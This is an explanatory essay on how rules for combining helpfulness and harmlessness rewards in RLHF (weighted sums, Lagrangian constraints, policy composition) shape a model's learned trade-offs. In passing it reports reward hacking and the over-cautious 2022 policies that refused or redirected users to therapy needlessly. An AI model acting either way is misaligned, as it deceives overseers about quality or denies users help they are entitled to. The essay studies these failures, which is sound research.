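# How the rule for combining training rewards relates to the trade-offs a policy learns

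## How helpfulness and harmlessness signals reach one policy

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. A second phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant. One part of that phase is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies and training makes the kind they preferred more probable. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one of several post-training methods, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also covers supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

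Helpfulness and harmlessness are two of the qualities developers commonly train assistants for. Each can supply its own training signal, but both signals update the same network parameters, so the developer has to choose a formula or procedure for combining them, called the *combination rule*. The simplest is a weighted sum. Other rules enforce a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, look for Pareto-optimal compromises, or use products, minimums and gates. A model trained under a weighted sum does not necessarily go on to weigh helping against avoiding harm in the same proportions. That would require several assumptions to hold, and each can fail independently of the others.

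### From comparisons to a trained policy

Training starts from preference data: a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that a person (or, often, another model) judged better. With many such comparisons developers train a *reward model*, typically a language model with an extra output that returns a single number for a response. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, ties those numbers to choices. If r is the score, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

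1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

A one-point lead means a predicted preference of 73 per cent, and a two-point lead means 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scorer until these predictions fit the labels. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. When two scorers are used together, nothing in this method makes a point of helpfulness worth as much as a point of harmlessness. Developers train a *cost model* in the same way, but on judgements of harm, so a higher score is worse.

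The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The training algorithm samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm for this. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and updates the policy directly on the labelled pairs.

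Reward models make mistakes, and a policy under enough pressure to raise its score will drift towards responses that exploit them. Developers therefore hold the policy near a *reference model*, the model from which reinforcement learning starts. Take a response's probability under the policy, divide it by the same response's probability under the reference model, and take the logarithm: this is the *log-ratio*. Its average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. Training then maximises

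average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives the usual motives: keeping the model's linguistic competence and preventing reward hacking, which means earning a high score without the quality the score stands for. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) the reference model also figures as a strong baseline that already encodes knowledge and safe behaviour. If so, some of a trained policy's caution may predate the combination rule altogether, which complicates any attempt to read the rule off the policy.

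### The 2022 data and the tension in it

Much of the later discussion goes back to experiments in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), for which Anthropic collected preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers talked with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply; for the red-teaming data, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more harmful* one. The core dataset, now public as part of HH-RLHF, held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Crowdworkers were mostly left to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves, and their choices matched those of Anthropic staff only about 63 per cent of the time.

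To measure the tension, the team trained reward models on mixtures that ran from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of ten percentage points, with the total fixed at 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other. A reward model that had learned nothing about harm would be right half the time, so one that falls well below half has learned a preference that leads it to the wrong answer, for example a preference for any reply that complies.

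Training on both kinds of data repaired most of this, especially in large models. When the team raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5 per cent in the 52-billion-parameter model. A single reward model, trained on the mixture, supplied the score for reinforcement learning, so the two goals were combined through the training data rather than by a formula over two separate rewards.

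Early in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, and it is easier to learn than a useful answer. Red-teamers had marked the worse reply, so the data also contained little information about good responses to harmful requests. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

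Some of this tension surely comes from the way the data was collected rather than the two goals themselves. Anthropic's next step, *Constitutional AI* (2022), started with models trained only on helpfulness feedback and took its harmlessness judgements from an AI system that applied written principles. Anthropic (2023) reported that in crowdworkers' comparisons, the resulting assistants were more helpful and more harmless than those trained with standard RLHF, and that they were much less evasive.

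The conflict has not gone away, though. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset still downloaded over 28,000 times a month. When the right reply was an answer and the wrong one a refusal, the models trained only on harmlessness picked the right reply about 6 per cent of the time. On an easy set of ordinary instruction-following comparisons, they were right 18 per cent of the time. These were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Bai and colleagues had already found that the conflict affects small models most, so the size of the effect may not transfer to current systems.

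### A prompt with three possible replies

A prompt is a *conflict case* when the most helpful response to it is not the most harmless one. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples with scores. The helpfulness score comes from a public reward model, and the harmlessness score comes from a public cost model with the sign reversed, so higher is better on both.

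One prompt asked for a US senator's home address. A reply that gave a purported address scored 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness, while a reply that declined scored −0.46 and 15.13. Another prompt asked for help with a phishing website. A refusal that only called phishing a serious crime scored −5.06 for helpfulness and 18.50 for harmlessness. A refusal that also offered guidance on a legitimate site scored 11.81 and 12.31. The second refusal scored about 6 points lower on harmlessness but about 17 points higher on helpfulness, which many people would consider a worthwhile trade-off.

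Helpfulness and harmlessness scores can conflict even when there is no real trade-off. Of two near-identical refusals of the address request, one scored 0.25 points higher on one goal and 2.69 points lower on the other, a disagreement that Vu and colleagues attribute to phrasing. It is also unclear how common conflict is. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for the two goals, 50 to 60 per cent of the pairs their method selected for labelling were in conflict, but the method is more likely to select such pairs.

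Raw scores like these are awkward to calculate with, so a simpler case will serve for comparing rules. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet and does not say whose it is. The model could give full instructions, explain in general terms how such locks work, or refuse. Let the scores run from 0 to 1:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0 |
| Partial answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
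| Refusal | 0 | 1 |

One response dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. No response dominates any other, because each step down the table loses helpfulness and gains harmlessness. All three therefore lie on the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve unless another gets worse. The scores alone don't determine which response to give. The partial answer is deliberately a mediocre compromise, because combination rules differ most in how they treat compromises.

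Whole policies also sit on such a front. Overman and Bayati (2025) point out in *Conformal Arbitrage* that RLHF, DPO, Constitutional AI and multi-objective fine-tuning each deliver a single operating point on it. Many different rules could lead to the same point, so knowing a policy's point is not enough to identify the rule that produced it.

### What it would mean for the rule to carry over

Here, a *drive* is a learned disposition that favours one kind of action across many contexts, such as helping or avoiding harm. Calling it a drive does not imply that the policy has feelings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A drive does not require such prediction, so even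 a simple habit of refusing would count if it appeared in enough different contexts.

The *learned trade-off* is how a policy's choices in conflict cases vary with how much is at stake for each objective. For example, a policy might give full instructions for the filing cabinet seven times in ten, but only once in ten if the user adds that the cabinet belongs to an employer. Because the trade-off is a pattern across many such variations, a single choice reveals little about it. *Carry-over* is any match between the combination rule in training and this learned trade-off.

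A policy's trade-offs can match the combination rule in three senses, from weakest to strongest. Carry-over on familiar prompts means only that the policy makes the choices the rule favours on prompts like those in training. Carry-over to new conflicts means that the policy makes the same trade-off in cases that training did not cover, with other kinds of harm or other stakes. Carry-over in mechanism means that one part of the network estimates helpfulness, another part estimates harm, and the network combines the two estimates by the rule used in training.

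A policy can match the rule on familiar prompts without matching it elsewhere. Ngo and colleagues recount a toy experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. During training there were more boxes than keys, so picking up every key made sense. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys even though it didn't need most of them. "Open boxes" and "collect keys" had produced the same behaviour in training, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

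Conflict cases leave the same gap. If every dangerous request in training concerned weapons or drugs, and no safe request did, a policy that refused on those two topics would score as well as a policy that estimated harm. But the first policy would answer a question about how to loosen the bolts on someone's scaffolding, while the second could recognize the danger and refuse.

A policy could also extend the right trade-off to new conflicts without weighing helpfulness against harm. Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward models "may essentially be learning to first classify the data" and then to pick a score according to the class. A policy could likewise classify a request and produce the style of reply that fits its class. If the classes were fine enough, its choices would be indistinguishable from those of a network that compares estimates of helpfulness and harm. Conversely, a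 network might contain the training rule intact and still choose badly in an unfamiliar domain because its estimate of the harm there is wrong. Looking inside a network is therefore no substitute for testing its choices.

### The argument for carry-over

The argument for expecting the reward rule to carry over to the policy's trade-offs has four premises. If training reaches the best policy under the combined reward, and the weights in the formula are the ones that take effect, then the policy chooses as the rule prescribes on familiar prompts. If behaviour in training also determines the trade-off in new conflicts, the policy follows the rule there too. And if the behaviour comes from separate drives that the network weighs, there is a place inside the network where the rule could operate. Each premise can fail in a different way. A false premise would remove this reason for expecting carry-over,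 but it would not prove that carry-over never happens, since a policy might match the rule for some other reason.

1. *Training reaches the optimum of the combined reward.* The relevant optimum includes the KL penalty. To refute the premise, researchers would have to find another policy, within reach of the same network, that does clearly better by the same combined measure on the same prompts. The over-cautious policies of 2022 suggest how a shortfall can arise, if refusing is easier to learn than helping and training stops before the rest has caught up.

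2. *The written weights are the weights that act.* The *written weight* is the number the developer puts in the formula; the *effective weight* is the relative influence a signal has on the actual parameter updates. A training run in which the two come apart refutes the premise for that run. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) contains a plain case, with equal weights on harmlessness, a stand-in for helpfulness and conciseness. The harmlessness score came from a classifier of toxic language and stood at 0.999 out of 1 before training began. With so little room to change, it could hardly steer the updates, whatever its weight.

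3. *Behaviour in training fixes the trade-off in new conflicts.* Two policies that choose alike on the training prompts and then trade helpfulness against harm differently in new cases would refute this. The key-collecting agent is a counterexample from a toy world. For language models the test has to vary the stakes in situations that training left out, because agreement on familiar prompts is exactly what both policies would show.

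4. *Behaviour comes from separate internal drives that the network weighs.* The premise fails if a classification of the request settles the reply before any comparison takes place. It also fails if researchers who intervene on a network cannot change its tendency to help without changing its tendency to avoid harm. Tanwar and Atanasova found that nearly half of the neurons they associated with helpfulness and harmlessness were common to both, which counts somewhat against clean separation. Their networks were reward models, however, and a policy that learns from a scorer's output need not share the scorer's internal layout.

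## Weighted sums of rewards

A weighted sum multiplies each reward by a fixed number and adds the results. If h is a response's helpfulness score and s its harmlessness score, the combined reward is

r = a × h + b × s,

where a and b are the written weights. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, describe this as the most common way to turn several objectives into one. It is also the rule with the strongest theoretical case for carry-over. When training includes a KL penalty, there is a simple formula for the best possible policy, and the written weights appear in it unchanged.

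### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the policy gives to response y, q(y) the probability that the reference model gives to it, and r(y) its reward. The training objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, is then

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

where Σ runs over all possible responses. Because r(y) is the same as β log e^(r(y)/β), both terms fit under one logarithm:

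J(p) = −β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / (q(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ).

The quantity q(y) e^(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z, turns it into one:

t(y) = q(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of t, the objective becomes

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ t).

Z does not depend on the policy, so training can only affect the second term. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The unique best policy is therefore t, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Any other policy p scores lower by exactly β × KL(p ‖ t). *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses this identity to bound the error of a method for predicting what reinforcement learning will produce.

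Z cancels in a comparison between two responses A and B:

t(A) / t(B) = q(A) / q(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

With β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores changes nothing, but their scale matters because doubling the helpfulness scores has the same effect as doubling their weight.

### How the weights enter the log-ratios

Substituting the weighted sum for r and taking logarithms gives

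log( t(y) / q(y) ) = (a/β) h(y) + (b/β) s(y) − log Z.

Now suppose the developer also trains two other policies, one on helpfulness alone and one on harmlessness alone, with the same reference model and the same β. By the same formula, the log-ratio of the first is H(y) = h(y)/β minus a constant for the prompt, and the log-ratio of the second is S(y) = s(y)/β minus another constant. It follows that

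log( t(y) / q(y) ) = a × H(y) + b × S(y) + a constant for the prompt.

The log-ratios add, weighted by a and b. If a and b sum to 1, the reference model cancels out, and t is proportional to the helpful policy's probability raised to the power a times the harmless policy's probability raised to the power b.

This predicts a fixed exchange rate in the learned trade-off. If one response is a point less harmless than another, it must be b/a points more helpful to make up for it, whether the stakes are low or high. If a policy required more and more helpfulness to offset each further point of harm, it would not be following a weighted sum of these scores. The overall size of the weights matters only relative to β, so doubling both weights has the same effect as halving β.

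The derivation rests on three assumptions.

- The policy can be any probability distribution over responses. A real network has a fixed number of parameters and can represent only some of them.
- Each policy in the equation is the exact optimum for its own reward.
- All the policies share one reference model and one value of β.

The first assumption allows the policy to be anything, so its behaviour on one prompt places no limit on its behaviour on another, and the formula gives no prediction for prompts outside training. Any carry-over to new conflicts has to come from how real networks generalise. The result also describes only the network's output probabilities, not how it computes them.

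### The filing cabinet with equal weights

In the filing-cabinet example, let both weights be 0.5, let β be 0.1, and let the reference model give the three responses equal probability.

| Response | Combined reward r | e^(r/β) | Probability under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.5 | 148.4 | 42% |
| Partial answer | 0.4 | 54.6 | 16% |
| Refusal | 0.5 | 148.4 | 42% |

The policy mostly alternates between the two extremes. It gives the partial answer 16 per cent of the time only because the KL penalty keeps it close to a reference model that gives that answer a third of the time. The partial answer's share would be 31 per cent with β = 1 and about 0.3 per cent with β = 0.02.

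No choice of weights that add up to 1 would put the partial answer first, because its combined reward is always 0.4 and the better of the two extremes always gets at least 0.5. A small change in the weights can greatly shift the balance between the extremes. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the full answer's share from 42 to 79 per cent.

A weighted sum can favour a compromise. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case in which a response is a number y between 0 and 1, with scores 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². The middle response scores 0.75 on both, while either extreme scores 1 on one and 0 on the other, so maximising an equal-weight sum without a KL penalty always selects the middle. In the phishing example, equal weights on the raw scores also favour the refusal that offered legitimate help,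 with 12.06 against 6.72 for the bare refusal. The partial answer about the filing cabinet loses because it gives up more on each score than it gains on the other.

### Whether weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights "provably fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". A front is non-convex where it has a dent, meaning that a point on it lies below the straight line between two others. If the claim held for language models in general, some worthwhile trade-offs could not be reached by any weighted sum.

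The claim is correct for single responses. The partial answer, for example, is on the Pareto front, but no choice of weights selects it. The claim is also correct for deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. Qiu and colleagues show that some of these policies are Pareto-optimal without maximising any weighted sum.

Language models normally sample their responses, so a policy can mix responses at random. A policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half has expected scores of 0.5 and 0.5. This mixed policy dominates the partial answer, which scores 0.4 and 0.4, so the partial answer is no longer on the Pareto front once random policies are allowed.

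The same argument works in general because expected reward is linear in the policy, as Takakura and colleagues note. Mixing two policies produces a point on the straight line between their expected scores, and every point on that line is attainable, so the set of attainable scores is convex. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, established this for stochastic policies. Qiu and colleagues also proved that the set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Every Pareto-optimal stochastic policy therefore maximises some weighted sum with all weights positive.

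This condition already appears in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), which observed that the full Pareto set is necessary only when policies must be deterministic and the user's preferences are not linear. Otherwise, the policies on the convex hull are enough. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the convex hull as the policies that are best for some set of linear weights.

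The claim could still hold for real networks. One network may be too small to reproduce a mixture of two others, and then the set of scores it can reach may have dents. A deployed model that always gives its most probable response is also deterministic, even if it sampled its responses during training.

Lu, Wang and colleagues instead base their argument on the complicated, non-convex relation between a network's parameters and its scores. That relation makes the optimum harder to find, but it does not imply that the front curves inward, because even a very irregular function can produce a convex set of scores.

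Their experiments don't settle the question either. On a set of maths problems with Qwen3-8B, in the setting that favoured accuracy, adjusting the reward during training raised average accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and cut the average response from 701 to 619 tokens. A dent in the Pareto front could explain this, but so could faster learning, and the team found that some objectives stop improving early while others still have room to improve.

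A more practical weakness of weighted sums is that they give poor control over the trade-off. If part of the front is a straight line, as between the full answer and the refusal, every policy along it is optimal for the same pair of weights. In the filing-cabinet example without a KL penalty, any mixture of the two is optimal when the weights are equal, but only one extreme is optimal when they are 0.51 and 0.49. Qiu and colleagues prefer a different rule for this reason. With a KL penalty, the optimum is unique and the mixture shifts smoothly as the weights change, but the expected reward is slightly lower. In the example, the best policy has an expected score of about 0.48 on each reward, compared with 0.5 for the coin toss.

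All of this assumes that average scores are what matters. The coin toss gives a possible thief full instructions half the time. A developer who still prefers the partial answer must think either that the scores are wrong or that simply averaging harm over responses is a mistake. The second view is a reason to want a combination rule other than a weighted sum.

### Combining policies without training on the sum

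If log-ratios add, a developer could train one policy per reward and then obtain the policy for any weighted sum of those rewards without further training. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* to build a method called multi-objective decoding. For each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the method raises each policy's probability to the power of that policy's weight and multiplies the results. It then picks the token with the highest product. The exact formula applies to whole responses, so choosing token by token is an approximation.

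They also showed why the KL penalty is essential. Suppose there are four responses. The first scores 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, the second has those scores reversed, the third scores 0.5 on both, and the fourth scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, the helpfulness policy always gives the first response and the harmlessness policy always gives the second. The third response is best under an equal-weight sum, but neither policy contains any information that identifies it. With a KL penalty, every response keeps some probability, which depends on its reward.

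To test the method, Shi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then compared the combined policies with policies trained directly on weighted sums. The combined policies did worse when balancing harmlessness against humour, but generally did better on a summarisation task. The better results don't contradict the theory, because the comparison measured only reward, and a policy can get more reward by moving further from the reference model. Shi and colleagues couldn't directly measure the KL divergence of the combined policies.

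The method also worked with negative weights. Giving a weight of 5 to a policy trained for better answers and −4 to one trained for safer answers lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88 and barely changed helpfulness. A policy's log-ratio evidently contains enough information about harm to make a model either more or less harmful.

Shi and colleagues proved that small errors in the separate policies cause only limited losses in the combination, but their bound on those losses grows exponentially with the distance between the separate policies and the reference model. Their analysis also leaves out limits on what a real network can represent.

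### Comparing the prediction with trained policies

PoEM tests more directly whether log-ratios add after actual training. Hamidieh and colleagues trained a set of policies on one reward each (the *experts*), combined them by adding their log-ratios, and compared the result with a separate policy trained on the weighted sum of the rewards (the *target*). Almost all the language experiments used the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the tool-calling ones used the 1.7-billion-parameter version. Besides PPO and DPO, the team used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each relative to the others.

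The maths experiment had one expert for correct answers and one for short responses. The targets used weights of 0.5/0.5, 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8. The composed policy came within 1.3 percentage points of each target's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length, while the best single expert missed by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. This is good evidence, since neither expert alone could match both accuracy and length.

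In tool calling, one reward was for a correct call and the other was for keeping the reasoning before it to 168 words or fewer. The team kept the weight on correctness at 1 and varied the weight on short reasoning from 0.25 to 4. At 0.25, the target and the composed policy reasoned at similar length. At the higher weights, both reasoned much more briefly, with similar correctness. But the composed policy's distribution moved further from the target's as the weight grew, and at the two highest weights its reasoning was even shorter than the target's.

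For their other tests, Hamidieh and colleagues report two measures. *Reward error* is the gap between the composed policy's gain in combined reward and the target's, as a share of the target's gain. *Relative KL* is the target's KL divergence from the composed policy, divided by its divergence from the reference model. A value below 1 means that composing the experts gave a better prediction than simply keeping the reference model. These are the median results when the team used the written weights:

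| Rewards in the sum | Training method | Targets | Reward error | Relative KL | Targets closer to the composed policy than to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 16 text properties, such as formality | GRPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 32 |
| The same text properties | DPO | 32 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 13 |
| General-purpose reward models | PPO | 8 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | PPO | 3 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 3 |

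The text-property results needed a correction because the training methods discard the scale of the rewards. GRPO as used there divides each reward by its spread within a prompt, and DPO keeps only which of two responses won. A policy trained on a sum of many rewards therefore moves about as far from the reference model as a policy trained on one. But the experts' log-ratios partly cancel when added, which leaves the combined log-ratio too small, so the team scaled it up by a factor calculated from the experts alone. The maths comparison also used this factor, but the reward-model tests did not need it.

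The helpfulness and harmlessness test is the most relevant, but its results are weaker. Its two rewards came from separate outputs of one reward model, ArmoRM, and about half of the training prompts were harmful requests. The weights were 0.5/0.5, 0.75/0.25 and 0.25/0.75. All three composed policies were closer to their targets than the reference model was, but their relative KL of 0.58 means that more than half of the divergence remained unexplained.

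They also had a median reward error of 0.22. Hamidieh and colleagues tried two simple baselines. One used the most heavily weighted expert alone, and the other picked the best of several responses from the reference model. The better baseline had an error of only 0.07. Composition with weights fitted to the experts' actual log-ratios also reached 0.07, which suggests that the experts had not learned exactly what their rewards prescribed. It is hard to conclude much more from only three targets.

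### Whether training reached the optimum

Composed and trained policies could match closely even if neither is optimal. A small change to a network's parameters changes its log-probabilities roughly in proportion, and the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the separate gradients. Log-ratios could therefore nearly add well before training reaches the optimum. The maths and tool-calling runs lasted only 100 steps, so this is a serious alternative explanation for the match. The match would still be a kind of carry-over on familiar prompts, though not for the reason given in the first premise.

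Two of PoEM's results count against exact optimality. One comes from repeating GRPO training on some of the text-property sums with the prompts in a different order. The second run's reward gain differed from the first's by a median of 12 per cent. The optimum is unique, so two runs that differ cannot both have reached it. The difference between runs is also a fair standard for judging the composed policies. On the nine sums compared, the composed policies had the same median reward error as the second run, though the second run was closer on six. On maths, the composed policies were closer in distribution than the second run on two of the three targets.

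The team also checked the token-by-token approximation against the exact whole-response formula. If every policy were optimal, the exact formula would reproduce the target, at least at the right overall strength. The team estimated the exact formula for three text-property sums at two strengths each, and in all six cases it was further from the target than the approximation was. The check used only 16 prompts, but it suggests that the trained policies depart systematically from the theory.

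The DPO results are weaker still. The composed policies earned roughly the right reward, but they were closer to the target than the reference model was in only 13 of 32 cases. Matching the combined reward is therefore not enough to show that two policies make the same trade-offs. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that offline training may explain the weaker results, because DPO learned from a fixed set of responses, while GRPO and PPO learned from responses that the policy generated as it changed.

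### Fewer directions than rewards

The team trained 20 experts on the 20 text properties and measured the *effective rank* of their log-ratios, which estimates how many independent directions the variation occupies. It would be 20 if the variation were spread evenly over 20 directions, and 1 if all the experts changed the policy in the same way up to scale. The experts' parameter updates were almost independent of one another, but the effective rank of their log-ratios was only about half that of their rewards.

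A similar pattern appeared with ten public reward models. The log-ratios of nine experts explained a median of 88 per cent of the variation in the tenth expert's log-ratio, while the nine rewards explained only 50 per cent of the variation in the tenth reward. The gap was smaller when measured on the experts' own responses. Hamidieh and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that a reference model may have only a few kinds of behaviour that are easy to amplify.

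This makes it possible to predict some policies even when the new reward is not a weighted sum of the old ones. In one test, the team used experts trained on five small reward models to predict the policy trained on a larger reward model from the same family. On 325 of 347 prompts, the prediction was closer to that policy than a second training run was. Policies for other rewards were harder to predict. To judge in advance which predictions to trust, the team used a *coverage* score, which measures how well the experts' log-ratios account for the new reward on sample responses. Among 50 predictions of a left-out expert, 3 of the 23 with better coverage neither recovered half the reward gain nor got closer to the target than the reference model. The same was true of 15 of the other 27.

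If rewards tend to push a model along the same few directions, we should expect some agreement between composed and trained policies whatever rule combined the rewards, so that agreement is weaker evidence of carry-over. This doubt applies less to the maths and tool-calling results, because the experts there pulled towards clearly different behaviour. The finding also means that a policy may not learn all the distinctions in its rewards. For example, a harmlessness reward might distinguish ten degrees of danger, while the model mainly learns to refuse more often. The policy's trade-off would then be coarser than the weighted sum, even with the right weights.

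Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that real training may use no KL penalty or may not converge, and that they have not tried larger models or longer training. Their sample responses could also omit a rare way of exploiting a reward that the trained policy might learn. They varied the rewards but kept the training prompts fixed within each set of experts, and they drew the test prompts from the same datasets. The agreement they found is therefore evidence only about familiar kinds of prompt, not about conflicts that training left out.

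## Constraints enforced with a Lagrange multiplier

A developer who uses a weighted sum has to decide in advance how much added harm to accept for a given gain in helpfulness. It is often easier to specify how much harm is acceptable overall. The developer can instead set a limit on the average harm score and use the training procedure to find a weight that meets it.

The formal setting is a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit on its expected total. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within every limit. For an assistant answering a single prompt, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, but the reward model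 and cost model score only the finished response. With helpfulness h, cost c and limit d, the problem is to

maximise average h − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model), subject to average c ≤ d.

The averages run over prompts as well as responses, so very safe replies to some prompts can offset harmful replies to others.

### One cycle of training

To solve this with ordinary reinforcement learning, developers move the limit into the objective:

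average h − β × KL − λ × (average c − d).

This is the Lagrangian, and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. Policy updates raise the Lagrangian and multiplier updates lower it. When average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive, so multiplier updates increase λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a penalty on unsafe behaviour that grows for as long as the policy exceeds its cost budget.

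The best-known version for language models comes from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the two models score each response for helpfulness and cost.
2. PPO updates the policy to make responses with a high h − λc more probable, with λ held at its current value.
3. The algorithm compares a running average of the cost with the limit and adjusts λ by the rule log λ(new) = log λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit), where α is a learning rate.

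If λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 points above the limit, the rule raises λ to 1.08. If the cost were 2 points below the limit, λ would fall to 0.92. The step grows with λ, so a large multiplier changes faster than a small one.

Dai and colleagues also divide the policy update by 1 + λ, so the weights on helpfulness and cost are 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ) and always add up to 1. When λ rises from 1 to 3, the weight on cost rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the weight on helpfulness falls from 0.5 to 0.25. These are the written weights, and the effective weights may differ. The same problem arises in Constrained GRPO, a later variant.

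### Safe RLHF and its successors

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, started from Alpaca-7B, a model that gave roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies to their test prompts. Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to animal abuse. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on harmlessness, compared with 62 per cent when the team asked for a single overall preference.

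A limit on average cost requires a meaningful zero point, which comparisons alone cannot provide. Dai and colleagues therefore added a term to the cost model's training loss that uses the safe and unsafe labels to push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

The team ran the procedure three times. In each round, they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning from the previous round's policy. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round on, the team also attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies.

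On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also rated the final model above Alpaca-7B, by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Elo ratings are fitted to pairwise comparisons, and a 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons in four. These improvements can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round also added new data and later rounds included new attacks.

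Many researchers have built on the method, but no later version has clearly displaced it. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) supplied a larger set of separate labels and treated Safe RLHF as an established baseline, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended it to models that also take images. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still treated the limit on expected cost as the standard formulation. Other versions keep the constraint but replace PPO with direct preference optimization, or calculate the multiplier before training the policy.

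### The filing cabinet with a limit on average harm

In the filing-cabinet example, now without the KL penalty, a constraint could require an average harmlessness of at least 0.4. If cost is 1 minus harmlessness, this is the same as limiting average cost to 0.6. The partial answer meets the limit exactly and has a helpfulness of 0.4. A policy that gives full instructions 60 per cent of the time and refuses the other 40 per cent also has an average harmlessness of 0.4, but its average helpfulness is 0.6, so this mixture is the constrained optimum.

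The multiplier at this optimum, λ*, is 1, which is equivalent to weighting the rewards equally, so every mixture of the two extremes scores the same. With a smaller λ, the best policy would give only full answers and break the limit. With a larger one, it would only refuse and be safer than necessary. The multiplier alone doesn't determine the 60/40 split.

A KL penalty removes the tie. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each response equal probability, λ* is 0.96. The best policy gives the full answer about 56 per cent of the time, the partial answer 6 per cent and the refusal 37 per cent. It still mostly gives either the full answer or the refusal, because the constraint limits only the average harm and not how the harm is spread over responses.

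### Why the limit disappears from the final objective

For a fixed λ, the term λ × d in the Lagrangian is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. The policy update therefore maximises the average of h − λc, an ordinary weighted sum, minus the KL penalty.

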